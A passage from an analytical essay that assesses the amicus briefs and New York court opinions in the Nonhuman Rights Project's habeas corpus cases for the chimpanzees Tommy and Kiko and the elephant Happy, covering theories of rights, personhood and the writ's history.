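| Chimpanzee | Yes, in Tribe's view | No | No |

The court's view that being a person means having both rights and duties is wrong under both the interest theory and the will theory of rights. Under the interest theory, chimpanzees have rights without having duties. Under the will theory, infants and comatose adults are persons with no rights, and enslaved people had some rights without being treated as persons.

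The interest theory argument may also weaken the NhRP's case. If chimpanzees already have rights while remaining legal things, then having a right does not make someone a person. The legal theorist Visa Kurki, on whom Tribe relies, even titled a paper *Why Things Can Hold Rights*. A judge could accept Tribe's analysis and still say that article 70 covers only persons, and that Tommy is not one. Tribe also acknowledges that the law professor Jessica Berg disagrees about cruelty laws. She thinks they protect people's interest in preventing harm to animals, and so give the animals no rights.

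Tribe also questions the claim that chimpanzees cannot have duties. He cites the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who argues that a being has a legal duty if it is placed under one, whether or not it understands it. Kramer admits that imposing duties on animals that could not fully understand them might be unfair, but calls it "far from infeasible". Citing Kurki, Tribe adds that punishment could teach animals what is forbidden, which he compares in the brief for Happy to scolding a puppy. The comparison does not help much, because training an animal is not the same as holding it responsible. Tribe's stronger objection is that the Third Department treated the question as one of pure law, without hearing evidence. The NhRP later submitted about sixty pages of affidavits on social duties among chimpanzees, but the court had asked about legal duties.

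### Cupp and Carruthers on rights for humans only

Richard Cupp's argument does not require every person to bear duties. Andrews and colleagues present him as arguing that society gives infants and people with cognitive impairments "dignity rights" because they are human, not because they are rational or autonomous. "Humanity has historically been central to rights", Cupp wrote in 2013. Ships and corporations fit this view because the law makes them persons to serve the humans who have interests in them.

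The philosophers answer that Cupp confuses history with justification, because people may have appealed to humanity as a rough stand-in for something else that matters morally. They also accuse him of assuming what he has to prove, since the case is about whether only humans can be persons. They note that American law once denied personhood to many humans, including African Americans, women and children.

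That last point is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that being human was not always enough to have rights. Cupp can still say that it was always necessary. History also matters more in court than in moral philosophy, because common law judges are supposed to build on earlier decisions. Cupp's argument is therefore a better reason for judges to be cautious than for anyone to think that chimpanzees have no moral rights.

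The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that only rational agents have rights in themselves. Such agents must be able to make long-term plans and consider what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. Many humans cannot do this, but Carruthers gives two reasons to treat them as having rights anyway. First, there is no sharp line between rational and non-rational humans, and trying to draw one could lead to "all kinds of barbarisms". Second, people care so much about other humans that many could not live with a rule that denied some of them rights, so such a rule would threaten social stability. He thinks neither reason applies to animals.

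Andrews and colleagues reply that people have often drawn lines between humans, partly by comparing some of them to animals, and that people care about some animals more than about some humans. But the history of dehumanisation seems to support Carruthers, since it shows the danger of sorting humans by their abilities. The philosophers' better objection is that he protects non-rational humans for the sake of other people, as personhood-by-proxy does, when those humans should have rights for their own sake.

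Carruthers's two reasons for giving rights to every human are not reasons to withhold them from chimpanzees. A court could protect all humans without testing anyone's rationality and protect chimpanzees too. To exclude chimpanzees, he has to rely on his demanding definition of a rational agent.

### A hearing before a release

Even if a person does not have to bear duties, a court must still decide whether it can hear a chimpanzee's case. Tribe distinguishes habeas jurisdiction, the authority to hear a challenge to detention, from habeas relief, what the detainee receives if the challenge succeeds. He argues that the New York courts confused the two by rejecting Tommy's case without examining why he was in a cage.

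Tribe cites cases in which people got a hearing even though the law gave them few rights. In 1810, when slavery was still legal in New York, a court held that an enslaved man could use habeas corpus to challenge someone he said was detaining him illegally. New York judges also heard petitions for young children, psychiatric patients and elderly people who could not manage their own affairs. In an 1875 case about a child, the court first considered the petition and then found the restraint lawful, and Tribe recommends following that order.

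His modern examples are from Guantánamo Bay. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts had statutory authority to hear the detainees' petitions. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), it held that the detainees had a constitutional right to use habeas corpus. Neither decision settled whether anyone's detention was lawful. The Center for Constitutional Rights used the same comparison in its 2018 brief, which Choplin quotes. The courts had examined the president's claim that he could create a prison "outside the law", and the Center wanted them to examine the chimpanzee owners' authority just as carefully.

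Tribe's distinction prevents a person with a weak case from losing without a hearing. It less clearly helps a being whose personhood is disputed, because article 70 allows petitions only for a "person". A judge could still sign an order to show cause and decide about personhood after hearing both sides, as Jaffe did for Hercules and Leo. Tribe admitted that a hearing without release would not help Tommy and Kiko in practice, but thought it would help the law develop. In Happy's case he went further and asked the First Department to declare her a legal person with a right to bodily liberty, without using the Guantánamo cases.

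### Wives, children and innocent prisoners

Marceau and Wiseman compared captive animals to people in prison for crimes they did not commit. They called animals "unquestionably innocent" in their 2016 briefs, which Choplin quotes. They developed the argument in a brief for Happy, which their attorney submitted with the *Affirmation of David M. Lindsey* (2020). They wrote that dangerous-dog laws allow defences much like those in criminal law, including self-defence and provocation. People have also executed elephants for killing humans, electrocuting Topsy in 1903 and hanging Big Mary in 1916.

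Innocence is probably not the best ground for releasing Happy. The zoo did not keep her as a punishment, and every other animal there was innocent in the same sense. Innocence does not guarantee release even for humans. In *Litigating Animal Captivity*, Eisen (2022) cites *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), in which the Supreme Court said that federal habeas courts enforce the Constitution and do not "correct errors of fact".

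Marceau and Wiseman's family law examples are more useful, because they bear on whether habeas corpus can move an animal to a sanctuary. From the seventeenth century, the Court of King's Bench in England used the writ to protect wives and children from abusive men. The court could place them in a safer household, though the wives remained married and the children still needed a guardian. Moving Happy to a sanctuary would be similar, because she could not simply be set free.

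Eisen notes that New York courts usually reject habeas petitions about prison conditions, but may allow one from a prisoner who seeks a move to an institution "separate and different in nature". Eisen thinks that a move from a zoo to a sanctuary might qualify. Tribe expected a transfer to be the right remedy, but thought it premature for the court to rule on that before accepting jurisdiction.

Marceau and Wiseman joined several practising lawyers in a further brief for Happy, this time to the Court of Appeals. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Habeas Corpus Experts for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, Whitson, Johnson, Byrialsen and colleagues (2021) added that parents in the American Civil War used the writ to get underage sons out of the army. They were also more careful about history, acknowledging that husbands had used the writ against people who sheltered runaway wives. The 2020 brief had said the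 writ helped in "bringing about an end" to unjust practices, but the new one said only that it was "sometimes useful" in hastening their end.

### What the writ has done for humans

The greater caution was justified. Eisen, who supports using habeas corpus for animals, argues that Wise and the NhRP exaggerate what it has achieved. The writ frees people only from illegal detention, so it can coexist with legal but unjust practices such as slavery or mass imprisonment, and may even make them look more legitimate.

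James Somerset's case is the NhRP's favourite example. In the subtitle of his book about it, *Though the Heavens May Fall* (2005), Wise credits the trial with ending human slavery. But Somerset won because no English statute authorised slavery, and the judge said that a statute could have. The decision did not free enslaved people in the American colonies, where legislation allowed slavery, and few others in England went to court as Somerset had. Eisen adds that presenting the writ's history as a triumph suggests that the struggle against racism is over.

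One of Marceau and Wiseman's own examples supports Eisen. In 1839 an American judge freed Ralph Gould, a Black man whose captors said he was a runaway slave. Marceau and Wiseman cite this as a case in which the writ helped someone whom the law treated as a thing. But Gould was a free man with papers to prove it, so the judge was enforcing the rules of slavery by freeing him.

Eisen writes, less convincingly, that habeas rulings have not led to the release of prisoners from Guantánamo. But Tribe reports that a district court granted the writ to five of the six detainees in *Boumediene*, and that the five went free. Eisen is more convincing on the narrower point that the government won every time it challenged a detainee's habeas claim in the federal appeals court in Washington.

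The main difficulty for captive animals is that legislation usually permits their captivity. Federal rules even require primate cages to be built so that the animal inside cannot open them. A court could therefore accept that Tommy was a person, hear his case and still find his detention lawful. Eisen thinks the NhRP could more plausibly have argued that particular owners were breaking animal protection laws, but it chose to rely on a common law right to liberty.

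Eisen would also change the test for who can use the writ. A court would ask whether an animal has a substantial interest in its own liberty ("Does this animal feel the burdens of captivity?") rather than whether it is autonomous. In Happy's petition, the NhRP wrote pages on her mental abilities and only a paragraph on how elephants suffer in small spaces and isolation. Under Eisen's test, courts would focus on the harm that habeas corpus is supposed to prevent. The test might also admit far more animals than the NhRP's, which could make judges more reluctant to adopt it.

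### The earlier petitioners were human

The habeas corpus precedents involving enslaved people, wives, children, psychiatric patients and Guantánamo detainees all concerned humans. They show that someone could use the writ without bearing duties or having full legal status, but not that being human was irrelevant. Tribe himself writes that enslaved people used it "to proclaim their humanity". The precedents therefore do not contradict the First Department's statement in Happy's case, which Wills (2023) quotes in *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny 2022*, that the writ "is limited to human beings".

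In his brief for Happy, Tribe argues that excluding every other species violates what he calls common law equality. He compares the exclusion to a Colorado measure that denied gay people legal protections, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Romer v. Evans* (1996). The comparison has limited force, because nobody in that case doubted that gay people were persons. Tribe would first have to show that species is as irrelevant to liberty as sexual orientation is.

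He also cites courts abroad that have ruled for animals. In 2016, an Argentine judge ordered the release of a chimpanzee called Cecilia from a zoo, and she went to a sanctuary in Brazil. Another court in Argentina declared an orangutan called Sandra a person, and Colombia's Supreme Court ordered a bear called Chucho to be moved to a nature reserve, but higher courts overturned both decisions. In Pakistan, a court sent an elephant called Kaavan to a sanctuary, though not through habeas corpus. These examples show that judges can free an animal without requiring it to bear duties. But Eisen points out that the petitions for Sandra and Chucho alleged breaches of animal protection laws, the kind of claim the NhRP had declined to make in New York.

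## How the courts answered the briefs

On 8 May 2018 the New York Court of Appeals refused to hear the appeals for Tommy and Kiko. All five judges who took part agreed, and only Eugene Fahey explained his vote. The court accepted the philosophers' brief the same day, in its order in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. ex rel. Tommy v. Lavery* (2018). Accepting the brief only put it on file, so evidence of its influence has to come from Fahey's opinion.

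### What Fahey took from the philosophers

Fahey (2018), in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on Behalf of Tommy*, mentions the philosophers once. After listing the NhRP's evidence about chimpanzees' mental abilities, he writes that the philosophers "draw our attention to recent evidence" of chimpanzee autonomy. This evidence is the article by Beauchamp and Wobber whose definition of autonomous action the philosophers had used. He does not credit them with any of their arguments about personhood.

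Some of Fahey's reasoning resembles the philosophers'. He writes that the lower courts' refusal was based only on species, because they let infants and comatose adults keep their rights without bearing duties. The philosophers and Tribe had both made this point, but Fahey cites neither for it. He does cite Tribe, Marceau and Wiseman as doubting the claim that animals cannot bear duties. He then argues that it does not matter whether animals can, using a distinction from the philosopher Tom Regan, who was not among the amici. A moral agent can choose to act as morality requires, while a moral patient can be wronged. An infant is a moral patient without being a moral agent, and a chimpanzee could be too.

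Fahey disagreed with the philosophers on a central point. They wanted judges to define "person" consistently, but he thought judges should instead ask whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty that habeas corpus protects. The philosophers had concluded that Tommy must be a person because he was plainly not a thing. Fahey thought the choice between person and thing should not be "a simple either/or proposition", and he accepted that Tommy was not a thing but left open whether he was a person.

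Fahey also thought the lower courts had misread the precedent on transfers, which in his view allowed a move to a sanctuary.

He still voted to refuse the appeal because he expected that he would have had to rule against the petitions as repeats. He stressed that the refusal did not decide whether the NhRP was right. He also doubted that the court should have turned the organisation away in 2015, when the petitions were new.

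Some accounts overstated the opinion's support for the philosophers' brief. Choplin wrote that Fahey had "favorably cited" it, which is true only of the point about autonomy. Courthouse News reported that he had noted the philosophers' "compelling points", but he did not describe their arguments that way. *Confronting a manifest injustice* (Fenton 2018), by one of the philosophers, takes its title from Fahey's complaint that sorting every being into persons and things was "a refusal to confront a manifest injustice".

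### The philosophers' briefs for elephants

The NhRP's next New York case was for Happy, an Asian elephant. DiFiore (2022), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, and the two dissenting judges describe her history. People took her from the wild when she was about one, and she arrived at the Bronx Zoo in 1977. She lived with an elephant called Grumpy until two other elephants attacked Grumpy, and the zoo put Grumpy down in 2002. Happy's next companion died in 2006. The zoo then kept Happy apart from its only other remaining elephant, Patty, though the two could touch trunks through the bars.

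In February 2020 the trial judge, Alison Tuitt, found Happy to be "an intelligent, autonomous being" but had to follow the chimpanzee rulings. The First Department upheld the decision. In 2021 the Court of Appeals, which had refused to hear the chimpanzee cases, agreed to hear Happy's.

The philosophers had already adapted their brief for elephants. In November 2018, twelve of them filed *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers* (Andrews, Comstock and colleagues, 2018) in the NhRP's Connecticut case against R.W. Commerford & Sons. The Connecticut Appellate Court ruled against the NhRP the following year. *Brief for Amici Curiae* (Comstock, Crozier and colleagues), written for Happy's appeal to the First Department, kept the four conceptions of personhood from the chimpanzee case. Fourteen philosophers then signed the version for the Court of Appeals, *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers* (Comstock,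 Donaldson and colleagues, 2021).

Elephants are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are, so the philosophers added an argument from convergent evolution. Unrelated species can evolve the same trait when they face similar problems. Octopuses have camera-like eyes, as humans do, and birds and kangaroos walk on two legs. Elephants could therefore have the traits that matter for personhood without inheriting them from an ancestor shared with humans. Research has to establish whether they do, and the philosophers had better evidence than before because Happy herself had taken the mirror test. She was the only one of the three elephants in the study to pass.

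They also rewrote the argument about community. Comstock and colleagues' Wide view is much like social personhood. It makes Happy a person because humans took her from her herd and made her dependent on keepers. The Narrow view also requires a member of the community to have mental capacities such as beliefs, emotions and autonomy, and Tuitt had largely accepted that Happy has these. The Wide view is an awkward basis for moving her, because the zoo can reply that a move would break the ties to her keepers that, on this view, make her a person.

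The philosophers said more openly than before that there is "no defensible minimum threshold of capacities" that separates persons from everyone else. This would be little help to a judge deciding the next animal's case.

### What Happy needed and what she stood to gain

DeGrazia (2023) lists three more briefs from philosophers supporting Happy, by Christine Korsgaard, Martha Nussbaum, and Peter Singer with two colleagues. Korsgaard argued from the duties humans owe to Happy. Nussbaum and Singer each offered the court a way to decide the case without relying on how closely Happy resembled a human.

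In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Martha C. Nussbaum in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, Nussbaum (2021) applies the capabilities approach, which she developed with the economist Amartya Sen. This means considering what a being of a particular kind needs to live well and whether it has the chance to do so. Female elephants live in herds with their young and form lasting bonds. Joyce Poole, an elephant scientist, observed Happy doing only five things, of which only two, dusting herself and eating grass, were natural behaviour. Nussbaum considers this enough to show harm, even if nobody meant to hurt Happy. She argues that most cruelty laws miss such harm because they cover only deliberately inflicted suffering.

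Nussbaum also responds to evidence that Happy seemed settled. She argues that humans and animals in deprived conditions may lower their expectations to match, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. An elephant that seems content in a small enclosure may only have adjusted to it. But the same argument could be used to dismiss any sign of contentment, so it requires independent evidence of what elephants need, such as Poole's.

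Nussbaum still compares elephants with humans to some extent. She describes elephants' response to death as "much like humans" and cites the mirror test as evidence of a sense of self, which she calls necessary for autonomy. But she treats these as facts about how elephants live, and her argument does not require Happy to meet a human standard.

Singer, Comstock and Lerner (2022), in *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief*, argue as utilitarians, who judge an action by the total benefit and harm to everyone affected. They compare how much living alone harms Happy with how much visitors benefit from seeing her from a monorail rather than in a documentary. They leave out the zoo's income and conservation work because the zoo could pursue both without her. They disclose that the NhRP helped pay for the brief.

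Singer and colleagues' utilitarian case for moving Happy to a sanctuary relies on Poole's opinion that she would be much better off there and on the assumption that the drawbacks of moving her would be very small. But the zoo's chief veterinarian said that a move would cause her "substantial stress" and seriously endanger her long-term health. If he was right, the utilitarian case could favour leaving her at the zoo.

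The brief is stronger against the Third Department's claim that humans can bear duties "collectively". The three philosophers point out that Americans collectively elect the president, but this does not give American children the vote. They also imagine that scientists enhance an elephant's brain until the elephant has every human ability. If rights depended on what is typical of a species, this elephant would have none, which they call absurd. A defender of the species criterion could answer that rights come either from one's own abilities or from those typical of one's species. The philosophers reply that this would give disabled humans their rights for a different reason from everyone else.

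They also told the court that the three main traditions in moral philosophy agreed about Happy, citing Korsgaard for duty-based ethics and Nussbaum for the Aristotelian tradition. That claims too much, because agreement among three prominent philosophers does not show that their traditions require the conclusion.

### The case for leaving her at the zoo

The zoo said that Happy had daily baths, regular health checks and keepers she knew. It also said that she had a history of getting on badly with other elephants and had become distressed during short moves within the grounds. The sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants in captivity may be hostile to one another. The NhRP answered that Happy might form good relationships at the sanctuary. No court weighed the two sides' evidence at a full hearing.

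A zoo association and veterinary bodies filed briefs against the NhRP, and DeGrazia lists another by the National Association for Biomedical Research. Judge Rowan Wilson, who dissented, wrote that some opponents predicted the end of dairy farming, petitions to free neighbours' dogs and cats, and court cases over children's ant farms. He thought these predictions were too silly to need much of a reply.

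The philosophers' own work gives some support to the worry about farming, though the ant farms are easy to dismiss. In the book, they accepted that social personhood would probably extend to cows and chickens. The Wide view in their 2021 brief covers any individual who depends on relationships with humans and would suffer without them. Opponents could reasonably doubt that a ruling on those grounds would apply only to elephants.

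### Why the majority ruled against Happy

On 14 June 2022 the Court of Appeals ruled against Happy by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". No court in the country had applied the writ to an animal. DiFiore did not dispute the evidence that elephants are autonomous, but on this view it cannot help Happy, because autonomy is not what entitles humans to use the writ either.

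The majority accepted that the writ is flexible and has helped people whose rights the law did not yet fully recognise. But DiFiore wrote that extending it to an animal went far beyond the limits of that flexibility. She called it "odious" to compare an elephant to enslaved people, or to abused women and children. She added that the dissenters had found no source in law for an animal's right to liberty.

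DiFiore also objected to the remedy. The NhRP wanted to move Happy from one form of captivity to another, and DiFiore took this as an admission that Happy had no right to be free. In New York, she wrote, the writ succeeds only if the detainee is entitled to immediate release. She cited the precedent on which Fahey had based the opposite view but did not discuss it.

DiFiore then returned to the question of duties, writing that legal personhood is "often connected" with the ability to bear them and that animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". She cited the eleventh edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, in which the corrected quotation from Salmond would support the NhRP. But the dictionary has more than one definition of "person", and DiFiore did not quote the one she meant. She also found that the legal personhood of corporations did not help Happy's case, because humans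 act through corporations and nobody can hold a corporation in custody.

The majority was also worried about the consequences. DiFiore predicted an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", with disruption to farming, medical research and the keeping of pets. She also argued that judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species could use the writ, or when captivity was unjust. She referred to the concerns of the zoo and "the opposing amici", and rejected the NhRP's claim that these concerns were irrelevant. She did not name any of the philosophers on Happy's side in the main text of her opinion. She left philosophical debate to others and directed the NhRP to the legislature.

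DiFiore complained that the other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, left "autonomy" undefined. But Comstock and the other philosophers had given the court Beauchamp and Wobber's definition, and Rivera had also quoted Poole, who describes autonomy as self-directed behaviour based on freedom of choice. DiFiore's complaint about a missing threshold is harder to answer, since the philosophers themselves said that no precise one exists.

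DiFiore conceded that animals are not the equivalent of "things" under New York law. She described them as sentient beings with many legal protections but no right to liberty. This is close to the third category that the philosophers had resisted in their book. They had told the court that if Happy was not a thing, she must be a person, a conclusion the majority rejected.

### The dissents of Wilson and Rivera

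Wilson and Rivera had both voted in 2018 to refuse the chimpanzees' appeal, without giving reasons. Both dissented from DiFiore and agreed that an elephant can use habeas corpus, but they disagreed about what should happen next.

Wilson thought the word "person" in article 70 was irrelevant, because that statute only sets the procedure, so he did not try to show that Happy was a person. "Happy is an elephant", he wrote. The majority agreed that the legislature cannot narrow the writ. Wilson argued that the courts had confused the ability to grant rights with the ability to hold them. Humans can grant rights to elephants, and already do so through laws against cruelty, even though elephants cannot grant rights to humans.

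Wilson relied on history to argue that the writ is flexible. One of his main examples is the *Lemmon* case, in which New York judges freed eight enslaved people whose owner had brought them into the state. *Lemmon* is weaker support than it seems because, as Wilson reports, the first judge relied partly on a New York statute that freed them, so the writ was enforcing existing law. A better example is the case of Anne Bissell, a six-year-old whose father sought custody of her in 1774. Lord Mansfield accepted that the father had the legal right, but sent the girl to a school where both parents could visit her because he thought that best for her. He used the writ to override a recognised right, and to transfer the child without setting her free.

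Wilson also devoted several pages to the danger of comparing animals with enslaved people. He wanted to avoid the comparison by dropping the claim that animals are persons. Yet he had opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906.

Wilson proposed weighing the value of Happy's captivity to her, the zoo and society against the value of releasing her, instead of applying a test for personhood. He thought the captivity had little value to the zoo, which had already decided to take no more elephants. DiFiore objected that this would replace a question about legality with a judge's opinion about where an animal would be "better off". Wilson answered that judges decide child custody that way. He would have sent the case back for a full hearing, though he said Happy might lose.

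Rivera would have ordered the move at once. She argued that an autonomous being has a right to liberty that does not depend on legislation, and that Tuitt's finding of autonomy bound the court. In her view, captivity harmed Happy however well the zoo cared for her: "A gilded cage is still a cage." Rivera also said the majority's reasoning was circular, because the majority held that humans have this right for being human and never explained why being human matters. Her argument is closer than any other judge's to the capacities conception, but she cites none of the philosophers' briefs. She also does not answer the zoo's medical evidence in detail, which makes Wilson's proposal for a hearing easier to defend.

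The two dissenters cite only one brief on Happy's side. Wilson cites Wills and other UK lawyers, who argued that Happy could hold rights under both the interest theory and the will theory, since a representative could exercise them for her. Wilson also quotes Nussbaum, but from a 2018 article, not her brief. The other similarities in the table may exist only because judges and amici read the same books and cases.

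| Judge | Supporting briefs cited | Similar reasoning without a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Fahey, 2018 | The philosophers, on autonomy; Tribe, Marceau and Wiseman, on duties | The refusal rests only on species, as the philosophers and Tribe argued |
| DiFiore, 2022 | None in the main text | None |
| Wilson, 2022 | Wills and other UK lawyers, on theories of rights | Weighs benefits and harms, like Singer and colleagues; uses Hohfeld on rights and duties, like Tribe |
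| Rivera, 2022 | None | Bases the right to liberty on autonomy, like the philosophers |

### Later cases in other states

The NhRP has continued to bring cases elsewhere. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs could not use habeas corpus because they were not persons. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear a case in July 2026, with Justice Welch disagreeing. The question was before the Pennsylvania Superior Court in October 2026, and the Hawaii Supreme Court heard argument on it in November.
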